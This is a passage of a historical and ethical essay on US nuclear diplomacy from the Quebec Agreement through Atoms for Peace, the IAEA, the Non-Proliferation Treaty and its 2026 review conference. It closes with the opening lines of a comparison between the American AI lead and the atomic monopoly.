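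The United States therefore still had a limited duty to make a reasonable offer, even though Stalin was likely to refuse it. It had to propose something like an inspected halt in its production of bomb material in return for the first uranium surveys, with the next exchange fixed in advance. It did not have to disarm first, reveal how to make a bomb or keep negotiating forever. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have kept its bombs and gone on making more.

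## American conduct toward Britain and the Soviet Union during the monopoly

The United States could keep its promises to Britain and avoid threatening the Soviet Union with the bomb, whatever Stalin said about international control. It treated Britain badly, but it never gave the Soviet Union an atomic ultimatum, partly on principle and partly because a war would probably have gone poorly.

### What Roosevelt and Truman promised Britain

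Britain had a better claim to a share in the American bomb than any other country. In 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely powerful explosive. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941. When Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead. A year later they lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to let them join the American project.

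Lord Cherwell advised Churchill in 1941 against leaving the work on an atomic bomb to the Americans. However much he trusted his neighbour, he wrote, "I am very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 ended the standoff. *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as printed by Atomic Archive, sets no expiry date for the requirement of mutual consent before using the bomb or telling others about it, or for Churchill's promise to accept whatever commercial benefits the American president thought fair.

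The terms for exchanging knowledge were narrower. Scientists working on the same problems would share their results fully, but the two countries would share know-how about large plants only where this helped to finish the bomb "at the earliest moment". A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would settle disputes. Britain exercised its right of consent once. Hymans (2023), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, points out that it explicitly authorised the attacks on Japan, and that most historians have shown little interest in this.

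Roosevelt and Truman each made a further promise about the period after the war.

| Document | Signed by | What it promised for peacetime | Who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, August 1943 | Roosevelt, Churchill | Consent before use, with no end date; no clear promise of plant know-how | Senior officials, but not Congress |
| Hyde Park note, September 1944 | Roosevelt, Churchill | "Full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes until both agreed to end it | On the American side, Roosevelt told none of his officials |
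| Washington memorandum, 16 November 1945 | Truman, Attlee, King | "Full and effective cooperation", undefined | Negotiators for the three governments |

The Hyde Park promise was the clearest of the three commitments and the least known. Roosevelt and Churchill made it in the same note in which they refused to tell the world about the bomb.

### The quarrel over "full and effective cooperation"

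In 1946 Attlee asked Truman for the designs and operating knowledge Britain needed to build its own plutonium plants. He argued that the public declaration of November 1945 had not mentioned sharing among the three partners because they had already provided for it, and that the know-how had built up in America only because the allies had agreed to put the plants there. Truman described the exchange in his memoirs, which a New Zealand newspaper carried (*Control of Atomic Weapons*, Papers Past).

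R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later summarised Truman's answer in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Truman said that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain to build plants, and that he had not understood it that way when he signed the memorandum.

Truman had a good case on the Quebec Agreement, which tied plant know-how to the wartime project. His reading of the memorandum, that it promised only basic science, is much less plausible. The day before he signed it, he and the two prime ministers had publicly offered to share basic science with any nation that would do the same. On that reading, the memorandum gave his closest ally only what he was already offering the Soviet Union.

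American negotiators also refused because they did not want plutonium production secrets in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Article 102 of the UN Charter required members to register new agreements with the United Nations, and the negotiators feared that a published Anglo-American deal would damage the talks on international control. The Canadian member of the Combined Policy Committee agreed with them about the Charter. The worry was reasonable, but the partners still agreed in July 1946 to divide all new uranium ore equally between the United States and Britain. Attlee had already complained that the Americans co-operated readily on raw materials, where they gained most, but much less readily where Britain would gain.

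### What Congress knew

Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy was mainly meant to put the American programme under civilian instead of military control. It originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but Congress made it much stricter after news of the Canadian spy ring broke in February 1946. The section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military knowledge, could carry the death penalty. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive, and Truman signed it on 1 August as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act contained no exception that would have let him honour the wartime promises.

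The senators who voted for the bill had not seen the Quebec Agreement. The encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes McMahon telling Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." He had reason to be polite, since he was speaking six years later to the man who had signed it. In 1947, Truman's officials had to disclose the wartime arrangements to the congressional atomic energy committee. Britain's right of consent was particularly awkward, as was its half share of the ore from the Congo when the American programme was short of uranium. Many in Washington regarded the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security. If Congress had known of the consent clause in 1946, it might well have tried to cancel it.

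Truman knew of the British claim. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) summarises a letter in which Attlee protested against ending the partnership and urged Truman to keep exchanging information with proper security. Attlee mentioned a bill that had passed the Senate, evidently McMahon's. If so, Truman had Attlee's written protest before he signed it into law.

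### Britain builds its own bomb

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers, meeting without the main economic ministers, secretly decided to build atomic weapons. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Cherwell had made the same objection in 1941. Both men were friends of the United States but did not want Britain to depend on its good will.

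The Atomic Energy Act was only part of the reason Britain built its own bomb. British officials had already begun contingency plans for plutonium in September 1945, and many of them thought a great power should have atomic weapons. But the Act removed the main alternative, relying on a partnership with the Americans. Churchill, back in office in 1951, at first doubted that Britain needed its own bombs and wanted "the art rather than the article". If Britain had had reliable access to American knowledge, more ministers might have agreed with him.

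By late 1947 American plants were running short of ore, while the equal division of supplies had left Britain with large stocks it did not yet need. According to Arneson, the American aims in the new talks included obtaining the British stockpile and a satisfactory share of Congolese ore. The resulting arrangement, known as the *modus vivendi*, took effect on 7 January 1948. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, and with it Britain's right of consent. The Americans got most of the available uranium, and in return Britain got technical information in nine agreed areas, so far as American law allowed.

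In practice the Americans shared less than the British had hoped. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the American atomic programme, connects the breakdown of cooperation with a dispute over the metallurgist Cyril Smith. In early 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who had told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would build weapons, defected in 1951. American worries about British security turned out to be justified, although in 1946 the Americans knew of only part of the risk.

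Britain meanwhile became a base for American bombers. *The American bomb in Britain* (2016) describes an informal and highly secret understanding soon after the war that prepared the way for American atomic bombs in Britain. American aircraft that might later carry them arrived during the Berlin crisis of 1948, and no explicit agreement governed their use. Britain therefore became a likelier target in a war that the United States could start without consulting it, in the same year that it gave up its veto. The British did not know the American plan for such a war. When Attlee flew to Washington in 1950, alarmed that Truman might use the bomb in Korea, Acheson had to restrain the president from promising to seek British consent.

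Britain tested a plutonium bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation returned only with the Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had made Americans feel vulnerable to Soviet missiles. By then Britain had its own bombs and bombers. The Americans resumed sharing because Britain had become more useful to them, not because they had accepted Attlee's argument about what they owed.

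### Whether secret promises bind a democracy

An American could say that Roosevelt had no right to make such promises. Congress represents the public, and a president who can commit the country in a private note can bind voters who never hear of it. The British also knew that the American constitution gives the Senate a say over treaties, so on this argument their reliance on one man's initials was a risk that turned out badly for them.

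But Britain had acted on those promises. It sent scientists to the American project, shared its research and gave up commercial claims, and the United States kept the benefits after it stopped honoring its side of the agreement. Someone who accepts payment under an unenforceable contract usually has to return the payment or its value. Britain's scientific contribution was real, although Attlee overstated what the country had given up when he said it had voluntarily stopped its own work. It could not have built the plants in wartime.

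The wartime notes could not take away Congress's power to legislate, so they did not bind the administration to keep every promise forever. They did oblige it to tell the responsible members of Congress about the promises before the vote, in secret session if necessary, and to offer Britain fair compensation for any that Congress refused to honour. Truman's officials were renegotiating the Quebec Agreement while McMahon's bill was before Congress, so they could easily have explained the conflict. Congress voted without knowing about the promises, and most of the blame belongs to the people who withheld them.

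Britain could release the United States from its promises under the Quebec Agreement, and it later did so by agreeing to replace it. The release is less convincing because the United States had already cut off most of the exchange of atomic information, although Britain's share of the uranium ore gave it something to bargain with. Britain's right to consent to the bomb's use was also the only outside check on the American weapon. So few people knew of this right that hardly anyone in the United States could defend it when officials wanted to end it.

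### Proposals for an ultimatum or a preventive war

The bluntest proposal for using the monopoly was to threaten the Soviet Union with war, or attack it, before it had a bomb. Some people on the left argued for this, as did some generals, and its best-known advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell.

Russell expected that two hostile atomic powers would eventually fight a war that might destroy civilisation. He thought only an international authority with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent this, and Moscow was refusing to accept one. He believed that while only the West had the bomb, a threat might change Stalin's mind, and that if it failed, the war would be short. In December 1947 he said he wanted an alliance strong enough to tell Russia to join on the alliance's terms or "we shall go to war with you". He was inclined to think Russia would give way.

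Scholars still dispute what Russell advocated. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) examined more than a dozen public statements and found none that called for an immediate, unconditional attack. Perkins concludes that from 1945 to 1947 Russell wanted an ultimatum and expected it to work. In September 1945 Russell wrote privately that an American war to set up a world empire could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. By May 1948 he was less hopeful, and told Walter Marseille in a private letter that he still favoured the threat, though "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

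Russell's later statements made the dispute worse. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", but in 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true" that he had advocated preventive war. Perkins thinks the early denials were accurate because Russell was denying only that he had urged immediate war. Perkins also thinks Russell later blurred the record to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that an ultimatum demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty hardly differs from a call for war. Perkins replies that Russell wanted Moscow to give up only its right to arm and make war.

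Perkins is more persuasive about what Russell wrote, but the distinction would have mattered little to the people under threat. Russell conceded in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". His proposal would have broken the duty not to coerce.

Russell defended the threat by arguing that it would save lives. Whether it would depends on how likely Stalin was to refuse, how many people the resulting war would kill, and how far the threat would reduce the risk of a later war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the Soviet Union alone carries a 10 per cent chance of a later war that kills 200 million people, an expected loss of 20 million. If an ultimatum would remove that risk, but carries a 30 per cent chance of refusal and a war that kills 10 million, the expected loss falls to 3 million. If refusal is instead 90 per cent likely, the war spreads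 across Europe and kills 20 million, and the ultimatum only halves the later risk, the expected loss is 18 million now and 10 million later, or 28 million in total, which is worse than doing nothing. Russell's own opinion of Stalin's likely answer moved a long way between these two cases in about a year. Even if the favourable numbers were right, they would not settle whether a government may kill the people of one city to reduce a danger to others.

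Russell cared mainly about having one authority and thought America the least bad country to enforce it. The American political writer James Burnham went further and wanted American supremacy. In *The Struggle for the World* (1947) he argued that atomic weapons made a single dominant power unavoidable, and that the United States should take that position before the Soviet Union did. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military commentator George Fielding Eliot called for an ultimatum on atomic control backed by the threat of attack.

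Some American officers argued that striking first could count as defence. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, helped to write a government report on the bombing of Japan, which asserted that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force "intended for our eventual destruction". *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) also quotes a memorandum of April 1948 in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly favoured preventive war. These ideas reached the White House. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini tests recommended that the United States change its attitude to aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this, and marked the relevant paragraphs for him.

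The board was mainly thinking of an enemy preparing an attack, and did not propose a war simply to stop the Soviet Union from getting a bomb. But its wording could have applied to many cases between those two. In his covering letter, James Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, called the proposed first strike "retaliation".

### Attempts at atomic diplomacy

Stimson and Byrnes both hoped in 1945 that other governments would give way without an ultimatum because they knew the United States had the bomb. The bomb gave Byrnes little leverage at the London conference that September, where Molotov held firm on Stalin's orders. Stimson had warned Truman that such pressure would inspire the Soviets "to greater efforts" to build their own bomb.

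The most serious test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain and, with British help, supplied the city by air. The Soviet government had reason to think the bombers might carry atomic weapons, yet it kept up the blockade for nearly a year. The bomb may have helped discourage Soviet forces from shooting at the transport planes and risking a general war. But it did not persuade Stalin to reopen the land routes, and the airlift did far more to defeat the blockade than any implied threat.

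The bomb was a poor tool for winning concessions because a threat to use it over a limited dispute was hard to believe. For such a threat to work, Stalin had to believe that Truman would start another world war over Romania or access to Berlin. He was probably right to doubt that, and the small American stockpile gave him less to fear if he was wrong.

### Why the United States did not attack

A preventive war would have been far harder to win than Russell imagined. The United States had sent most of its army home after 1945, and few Americans wanted another war. In 1949 a military study, the Harmon Report, estimated the effect of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. In 1947 the United States had not had enough bombs for a fifth of them. According to Gentile, the report concluded that attacking all seventy would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not greatly weaken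 the will to fight, and might even strengthen it.

The Soviet army could also have retaliated in Europe. American planners thought it could easily overrun much of Western Europe, and by 1948 they hoped at best to hold it at the Rhine. The countries the United States wanted to protect would have suffered first, and the Americans would then have had to free them and occupy Russia. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), judged preventive war much less than a permanent solution to the problem of atomic weapons.

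Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last made it easier to put off war with the Soviet Union. A government that believed Groves's estimate that the Soviets would need up to twenty years to build a bomb had no reason to fight in 1947. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, adds that false hopes of controlling the world's uranium may have had the same effect. George Kennan saw another reason to wait. He thought Stalin was more patient than Hitler, so the West could contain Soviet power until the system weakened.

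Quester nonetheless thought that moral aversion mattered most, since a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The Pentagon study reaches the same conclusion, though it goes too far in saying that the Americans never seriously contemplated preventive war. Gentile's evidence shows that some of them did, and that their proposal reached the president.

Truman's own record gives this explanation some support. On 10 August 1945, having just ordered a halt to the atomic bombing of Japan, he told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". The remarks are recorded in Wallace's diary, which a commentary on *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* quotes. Truman made them in private, about an enemy country, the day after the attack on Nagasaki. That makes them better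 evidence than the statement in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", which a former president could be expected to write.

Even so, the restraint of 1945 to 1947 is weak evidence of American principle, because the United States could not have attacked the Soviet Union with any confidence of success. The later years are more informative. The American arsenal grew rapidly from 1948 and was still growing when the Soviet Union had few bombs and limited means of delivering them. An attack was becoming more feasible and the case for it more urgent, yet Truman still refused. In 1950 the Air Force removed Anderson from his post after he recommended preventive war in an interview. *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) covers the question up to 1955, when the United States had still not attacked. Soviet retaliation was a growing deterrent in those years and the danger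 to Europe remained, so there were always practical reasons for restraint. But these became a less complete explanation as American strength grew, and principle probably mattered more.

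## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to bargain with. In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) conceded that the monopoly had ended several years earlier and said he expected the knowledge to reach other countries eventually, "possibly all others". Over the next fifteen years, governments agreed on an international inspectorate and a treaty under which most countries renounced the bomb, neither of which the UNAEC had achieved. Both required much less of the states that already had the bomb.

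### A bank for bomb material

Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and fissile material (the uranium-235 and plutonium used in bombs) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it for medicine, for farming, and for power stations in countries short of electricity.

The idea grew out of a January 1953 warning to the State Department from a panel under Oppenheimer, which said the Soviet Union might be able to ruin the American economy permanently with 15,000 bombs, or perhaps with as few as 600. Sokolski, in *Early International Nuclear Controls*, quotes the panel's advice that both sides reduce their stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither need fear a sudden knockout. A bank was a way to start reducing stockpiles, because material in the agency's vault could not go into a bomb. The agency would only have to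 weigh and protect what it received, so nobody would have to search Soviet territory. Eisenhower said a great virtue of his plan was that it could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of designing worldwide inspection.

Deposits would reduce the danger only if governments deposited material faster than they produced it. Fischer, an official who joined the agency at its start, writes in the memoir *Looking back* that the planners therefore also had in mind an eventual freeze on production, which the agency would monitor. But monitoring a freeze means looking for undeclared plants, and the bank was supposed to make that kind of inspection unnecessary.

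The two stocks were also very unequal. If one country held 1,000 units and the other 100, equal deposits of 50 would take a twentieth of the larger stock and half of the smaller. Eisenhower left the ratios to private talks. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what others gave, the Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms, and Britain pledged 20. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. He thinks no technical device could have forced the two governments to shrink their arsenals before they decided to.

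### Molotov's objection

The Soviet government at first insisted that states renounce atomic weapons before anything else, as Gromyko had in 1946. Molotov also objected that a programme to spread reactors would spread plutonium as well. John Foster Dulles, by then Secretary of State, doubted this, and his aide Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. Smith recalled that when the Soviets later asked how the Americans would stop the spread, the best answer the Americans had was that "ways could be found".

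In May 1954 the Americans told Moscow that they would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. A bank of fissile material made little sense if only one side contributed, so that November they told the General Assembly that the agency might instead act as a clearing house, passing requests for material to countries willing to supply it. The official rejection that Summerscales describes was only the Soviet Union's first response to Atoms for Peace. In July 1955 it joined the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material. The Americans then partly revived the idea of a bank, and the agency's founding Statute still authorises it to store and protect fissile material.

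The nuclear materials bank that Eisenhower proposed never operated on a serious scale. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply foreign countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and impose its own conditions. By the end of 1959 the United States had made nuclear agreements with 42 countries. The agency would have had few customers anyway, because uranium was becoming plentiful and competitive nuclear power was further off than Eisenhower had claimed.

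### Why the agency inspects plants instead of owning them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, inspects nationally owned nuclear plants. Lilienthal's board had concluded in 1946 that such inspections could not provide security. Several changes since then explain why the IAEA conducts them anyway.

International ownership was easiest to arrange when only one country had large plants. By 1953 three countries had bomb programmes, Canada had a large research reactor, and Norway and the Netherlands had built one together without help from the Manhattan Project. American companies wanted to own reactors and feared losing foreign customers to the British and Canadians. The board had also relied on rich uranium deposits being rare, and prospectors were finding more. American officials believed it was too late to check whether either side had hidden bombs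 or bomb material, so even an agency that owned every known plant could not have guaranteed a world without bombs.

The Americans therefore settled for a lower standard. In 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, conceded that a government might divert enough material for twenty, forty or even fifty large bombs without inspectors noticing. He thought this tolerable because other countries would still have weapons to deter that government from using the bombs. His reasoning fits Coe and Vaynman's point that a limit above zero needs less monitoring than abolition. But it does little to reassure a country with no bombs whose neighbour has secretly built twenty. Sokolski criticises the programme for paying too little attention to small diversions.

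The table compares the IAEA's original powers with the plans of 1946.

| Question | Authority proposed in 1946 | IAEA under its 1957 Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs plants that make bomb material? | The Authority | States and companies |
| Who controls uranium mines? | The Authority, by ownership or supervision | States and companies |
| Where may inspectors go? | Every member state, including to look for hidden mines and plants | Places connected with projects that the IAEA assists or that states ask it to inspect |
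| What does an undeclared plant prove? | A violation, whatever its purpose | Nothing, unless the state has agreed to declare all its plants |
| What happens to national bombs? | States give them up | States keep them |
| Who punishes a violator? | The Security Council, without a veto in Baruch's version | The IAEA can withdraw help; the Security Council can do more, subject to the veto |

Where the IAEA had a right to inspect, its powers were strong on paper. It could examine the design of a plant, demand operating records, and require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Its inspectors would have "access at all times to all places and data and to any person" dealing with the items under inspection. They would report violations to the Director General, who would pass the reports to a Board of Governors. If the Board agreed that a violation had occurred, it had to inform the Security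 Council and the General Assembly. This resembled the arrangement Molotov had accepted in late 1946, in which a veto could block punishment but not daily inspections.

A state that joined the IAEA did not have to accept inspection, and its only legal obligation was to pay its share of the costs. It was inspected only if it received help from the agency or if a supplier insisted. India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that this would burden countries that needed assistance and spare those that had their own uranium. If inspection also followed the material through each later generation of fuel, a country that once accepted help would never be free of inspection. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism.

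Their complaint about unequal treatment was justified, since the countries with bombs opened nothing of military value to inspection. India wanted less inspection, although the complaint was a better argument for inspecting every country. It opposed inspection of natural uranium and obtained a phrase limiting the IAEA's rights to what was "relevant to the project or arrangement". Thailand, evidently with American encouragement, added a clause that let a state volunteer any of its nuclear activities for inspection. The clause later provided a legal basis for inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although some delegates had thought no sane government would ever use it.

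The IAEA had little to inspect at first. Its inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. American and Soviet views on inspection began to converge the following year, partly because neither government wanted more countries to have the bomb.

### The treaty of 1968

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. States without weapons complained that the drafts bound only them, and the two governments added an article on disarmament. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

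| Article | Who is bound | What they undertake | When, and who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them | At once; no inspection |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | At once; checked through Article III |
| III | Mainly all other members | To let the IAEA inspect all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and, for every member, to export only under inspection | Under an agreement with the IAEA |
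| IV | All | To respect each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and help one another to use it | No timetable; no inspection |
| VI | All | To "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament | No fixed date; no inspection |

The weaker states thus had to meet their obligations first, under inspection, in return for a promise with no date attached. Gromyko had refused a similar sequence in 1946. Fischer points out that the inspection system also resembled the one the Soviet Union proposed in June 1947, which the Americans and their allies had rejected as inadequate. Twenty years later, the American and Soviet governments accepted the method for other countries' plants. The main difference was that the 1947 proposal would have covered American and Soviet plants as well.

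Many countries accepted these terms mainly because of what they gained from one another. A state that gave up the bomb received an immediate promise from its neighbours to do the same, with inspectors to check that they kept it. That was valuable even if the five nuclear-weapon states never disarmed. Many members also had American or Soviet protection, and most had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. Stalin had been in a very different position, since his main rival was the state that would keep its weapons.

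The treaty has 191 members by the usual count, which includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and Israel had probably assembled its first devices by then. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now: the original five, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

According to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026), the number of warheads rose to more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026. Of these, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired.

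### India's test of 1974

Bhabha was concerned about the CIRUS reactor when he resisted inspection of natural uranium. Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to supply this research reactor near Bombay, and the United States sold India heavy water for it. India promised both suppliers that it would use their help for peaceful purposes, but neither required international inspection. The reactor started up in 1960, and India built its own plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS.

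The Indian government described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. Canada regarded the test as a breach of India's promise and ended nuclear cooperation two years later. The word "peaceful" was open to interpretation because engineers at the time still discussed using nuclear explosives to dig canals or release gas. Article II of the treaty avoids this ambiguity by forbidding every nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.

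Critics had seen the danger in advance. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton said that only a social psychologist could explain why countries with such terrible weapons wanted to spread the industry that produces them. American officials had asked the same question ten years earlier. John Hall of the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that if the United States withdrew, other suppliers who cared less about diversion would take over. Fischer likewise thinks governments could slow the spread of the technology but not stop it.

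Hall's argument justified supplying reactors with conditions, so it didn't cover CIRUS, which was supplied without inspectors. The suppliers gave up their best opportunity to insist on inspection and accepted a promise that India could interpret for itself. Inspectors could not have physically prevented the test, but they could have warned that plutonium was missing and left India unable to test without breaking an explicit commitment. After 1974 the main exporters agreed on common rules for nuclear sales, and in 1978 Congress tightened American law so much that Fischer dates the end of Atoms for Peace to that year.

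Summerscales also lists France and Pakistan among countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology and later built weapons, and says the treaty then legitimised these programmes. Of these programmes, the treaty legitimised only that of France, which had been working towards a bomb against American wishes.

Inspection has limits too. A member can lawfully build plants that bring it close to a bomb, then leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

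### Whether the five have broken Article VI

Many states without nuclear weapons say that they kept their side of the exchange and the five recognized nuclear states did not. The world's arsenals kept growing for almost two decades after 1968, mostly because of Soviet production. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer use a future renewal vote as leverage. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. In 2017 a majority of UN members, frustrated with the five, adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

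The five nuclear-weapon states reply that Article VI obliges them to negotiate but sets no date for disarmament. They can also point out that the number of warheads in the world has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak. This is a substantial achievement, and the United States and Russia accomplished part of it by negotiating treaties.

Recent developments make this defence harder to sustain. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes the continuing fall in the total number of warheads entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling retired ones. Military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, and all nine nuclear-armed countries were modernising their forces. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A failure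 to agree does not prove bad faith, because one government can negotiate honestly while the other refuses. But the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty would have to show a serious recent effort to negotiate, and modernising their arsenals while the last limits lapse is poor evidence of such an effort.

Defenders of the treaty often say it slowed the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled six devices and joined the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as non-nuclear states and sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

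It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. Fischer estimated in the 1990s that 40 to 50 countries could make a simple device, and thought that whether they did depended mainly on their security needs, including protection by allies. Countries that did not want the bomb were also the most willing to sign. Yet a government's security needs depend partly on what it expects its neighbours to do, and inspection makes that easier to judge. The treaty probably slowed the spread, but the restraint came mostly from countries without weapons, so the five nuclear-weapon states cannot count it as keeping their own promise under Article VI.

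### The review conference of 2026

Members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft to a decision because he saw no consensus.

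The most serious obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities that were under IAEA inspection. Many other states wanted the document to express concern that the IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

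Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Viet, however, said that more than one section of the draft had caused difficulties, and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The Arms Control Association warns in *Out of the Ashes* (2026) that the review process is becoming irrelevant. The treaty remains in force, and its members' obligations do not depend on agreeing on a document every five years.

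The dispute over Iran raises the transparency-security trade-off again. Two nuclear-armed states attacked facilities that Iran had opened to inspectors. A government deciding how much to reveal will notice that inspection did not protect those sites. However, the attacks do not show that inspectors supplied the targets, and Iran's own breaches were a major reason other governments distrusted it.

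### What an unequal bargain can satisfy

The bargain has done best at sharing benefits. By the mid-1990s the IAEA was spending about $60 million a year on technical assistance, much of it for uses, such as radioisotopes, that carry little risk of helping a country build a bomb. The bargain also did well on disclosure, though it may have revealed too much. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from East and West published most of what had been secret about civil nuclear technology, and France revealed how to extract plutonium from spent fuel. This helped countries without reactors judge what they were being offered, but it also helped any country that wanted a bomb.

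The treaty was a reasonable offer to a state that mainly feared its neighbours, but a much worse one to a state that feared one of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognised. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted Article II for itself. India had fought a war with China in 1962 and watched it test a bomb two years later, so it had a serious reason to refuse, although this did not excuse its use of Canadian help. The treaty also does not prohibit the five from threatening other members. They have given assurances against nuclear attack, but with exceptions and mostly outside the treaty.

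The five nuclear-weapon states face almost no outside checks. They have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, but they choose which ones, and nobody else can stop them from building or using weapons. By Pettit's standard, the treaty's other members remain subject to an unchecked power, and giving up nuclear weapons has made them less able to resist it.

Most non-nuclear states accepted that inequality voluntarily, which counts in the treaty's favour. But they accepted it in return for the promise in Article VI, so the five nuclear-weapon states now owe them progress towards disarmament, whatever the five may have owed before 1968. As a first step, the five could keep their warheads but stop producing bomb material and let the IAEA inspect the plants, much as the United States could have offered to do in 1946. Governments have discussed a treaty to end this production since the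 1990s but have not concluded one.

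## The American lead in AI compared with the atomic monopoly

No state has a monopoly on advanced AI like the one the United States had on atomic weapons in 1946. American companies have released the strongest models, but Chinese companies are only months behind. The United States has a larger advantage in compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, though it relies on foreign companies to make the chips.

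### The gap between American and Chinese models

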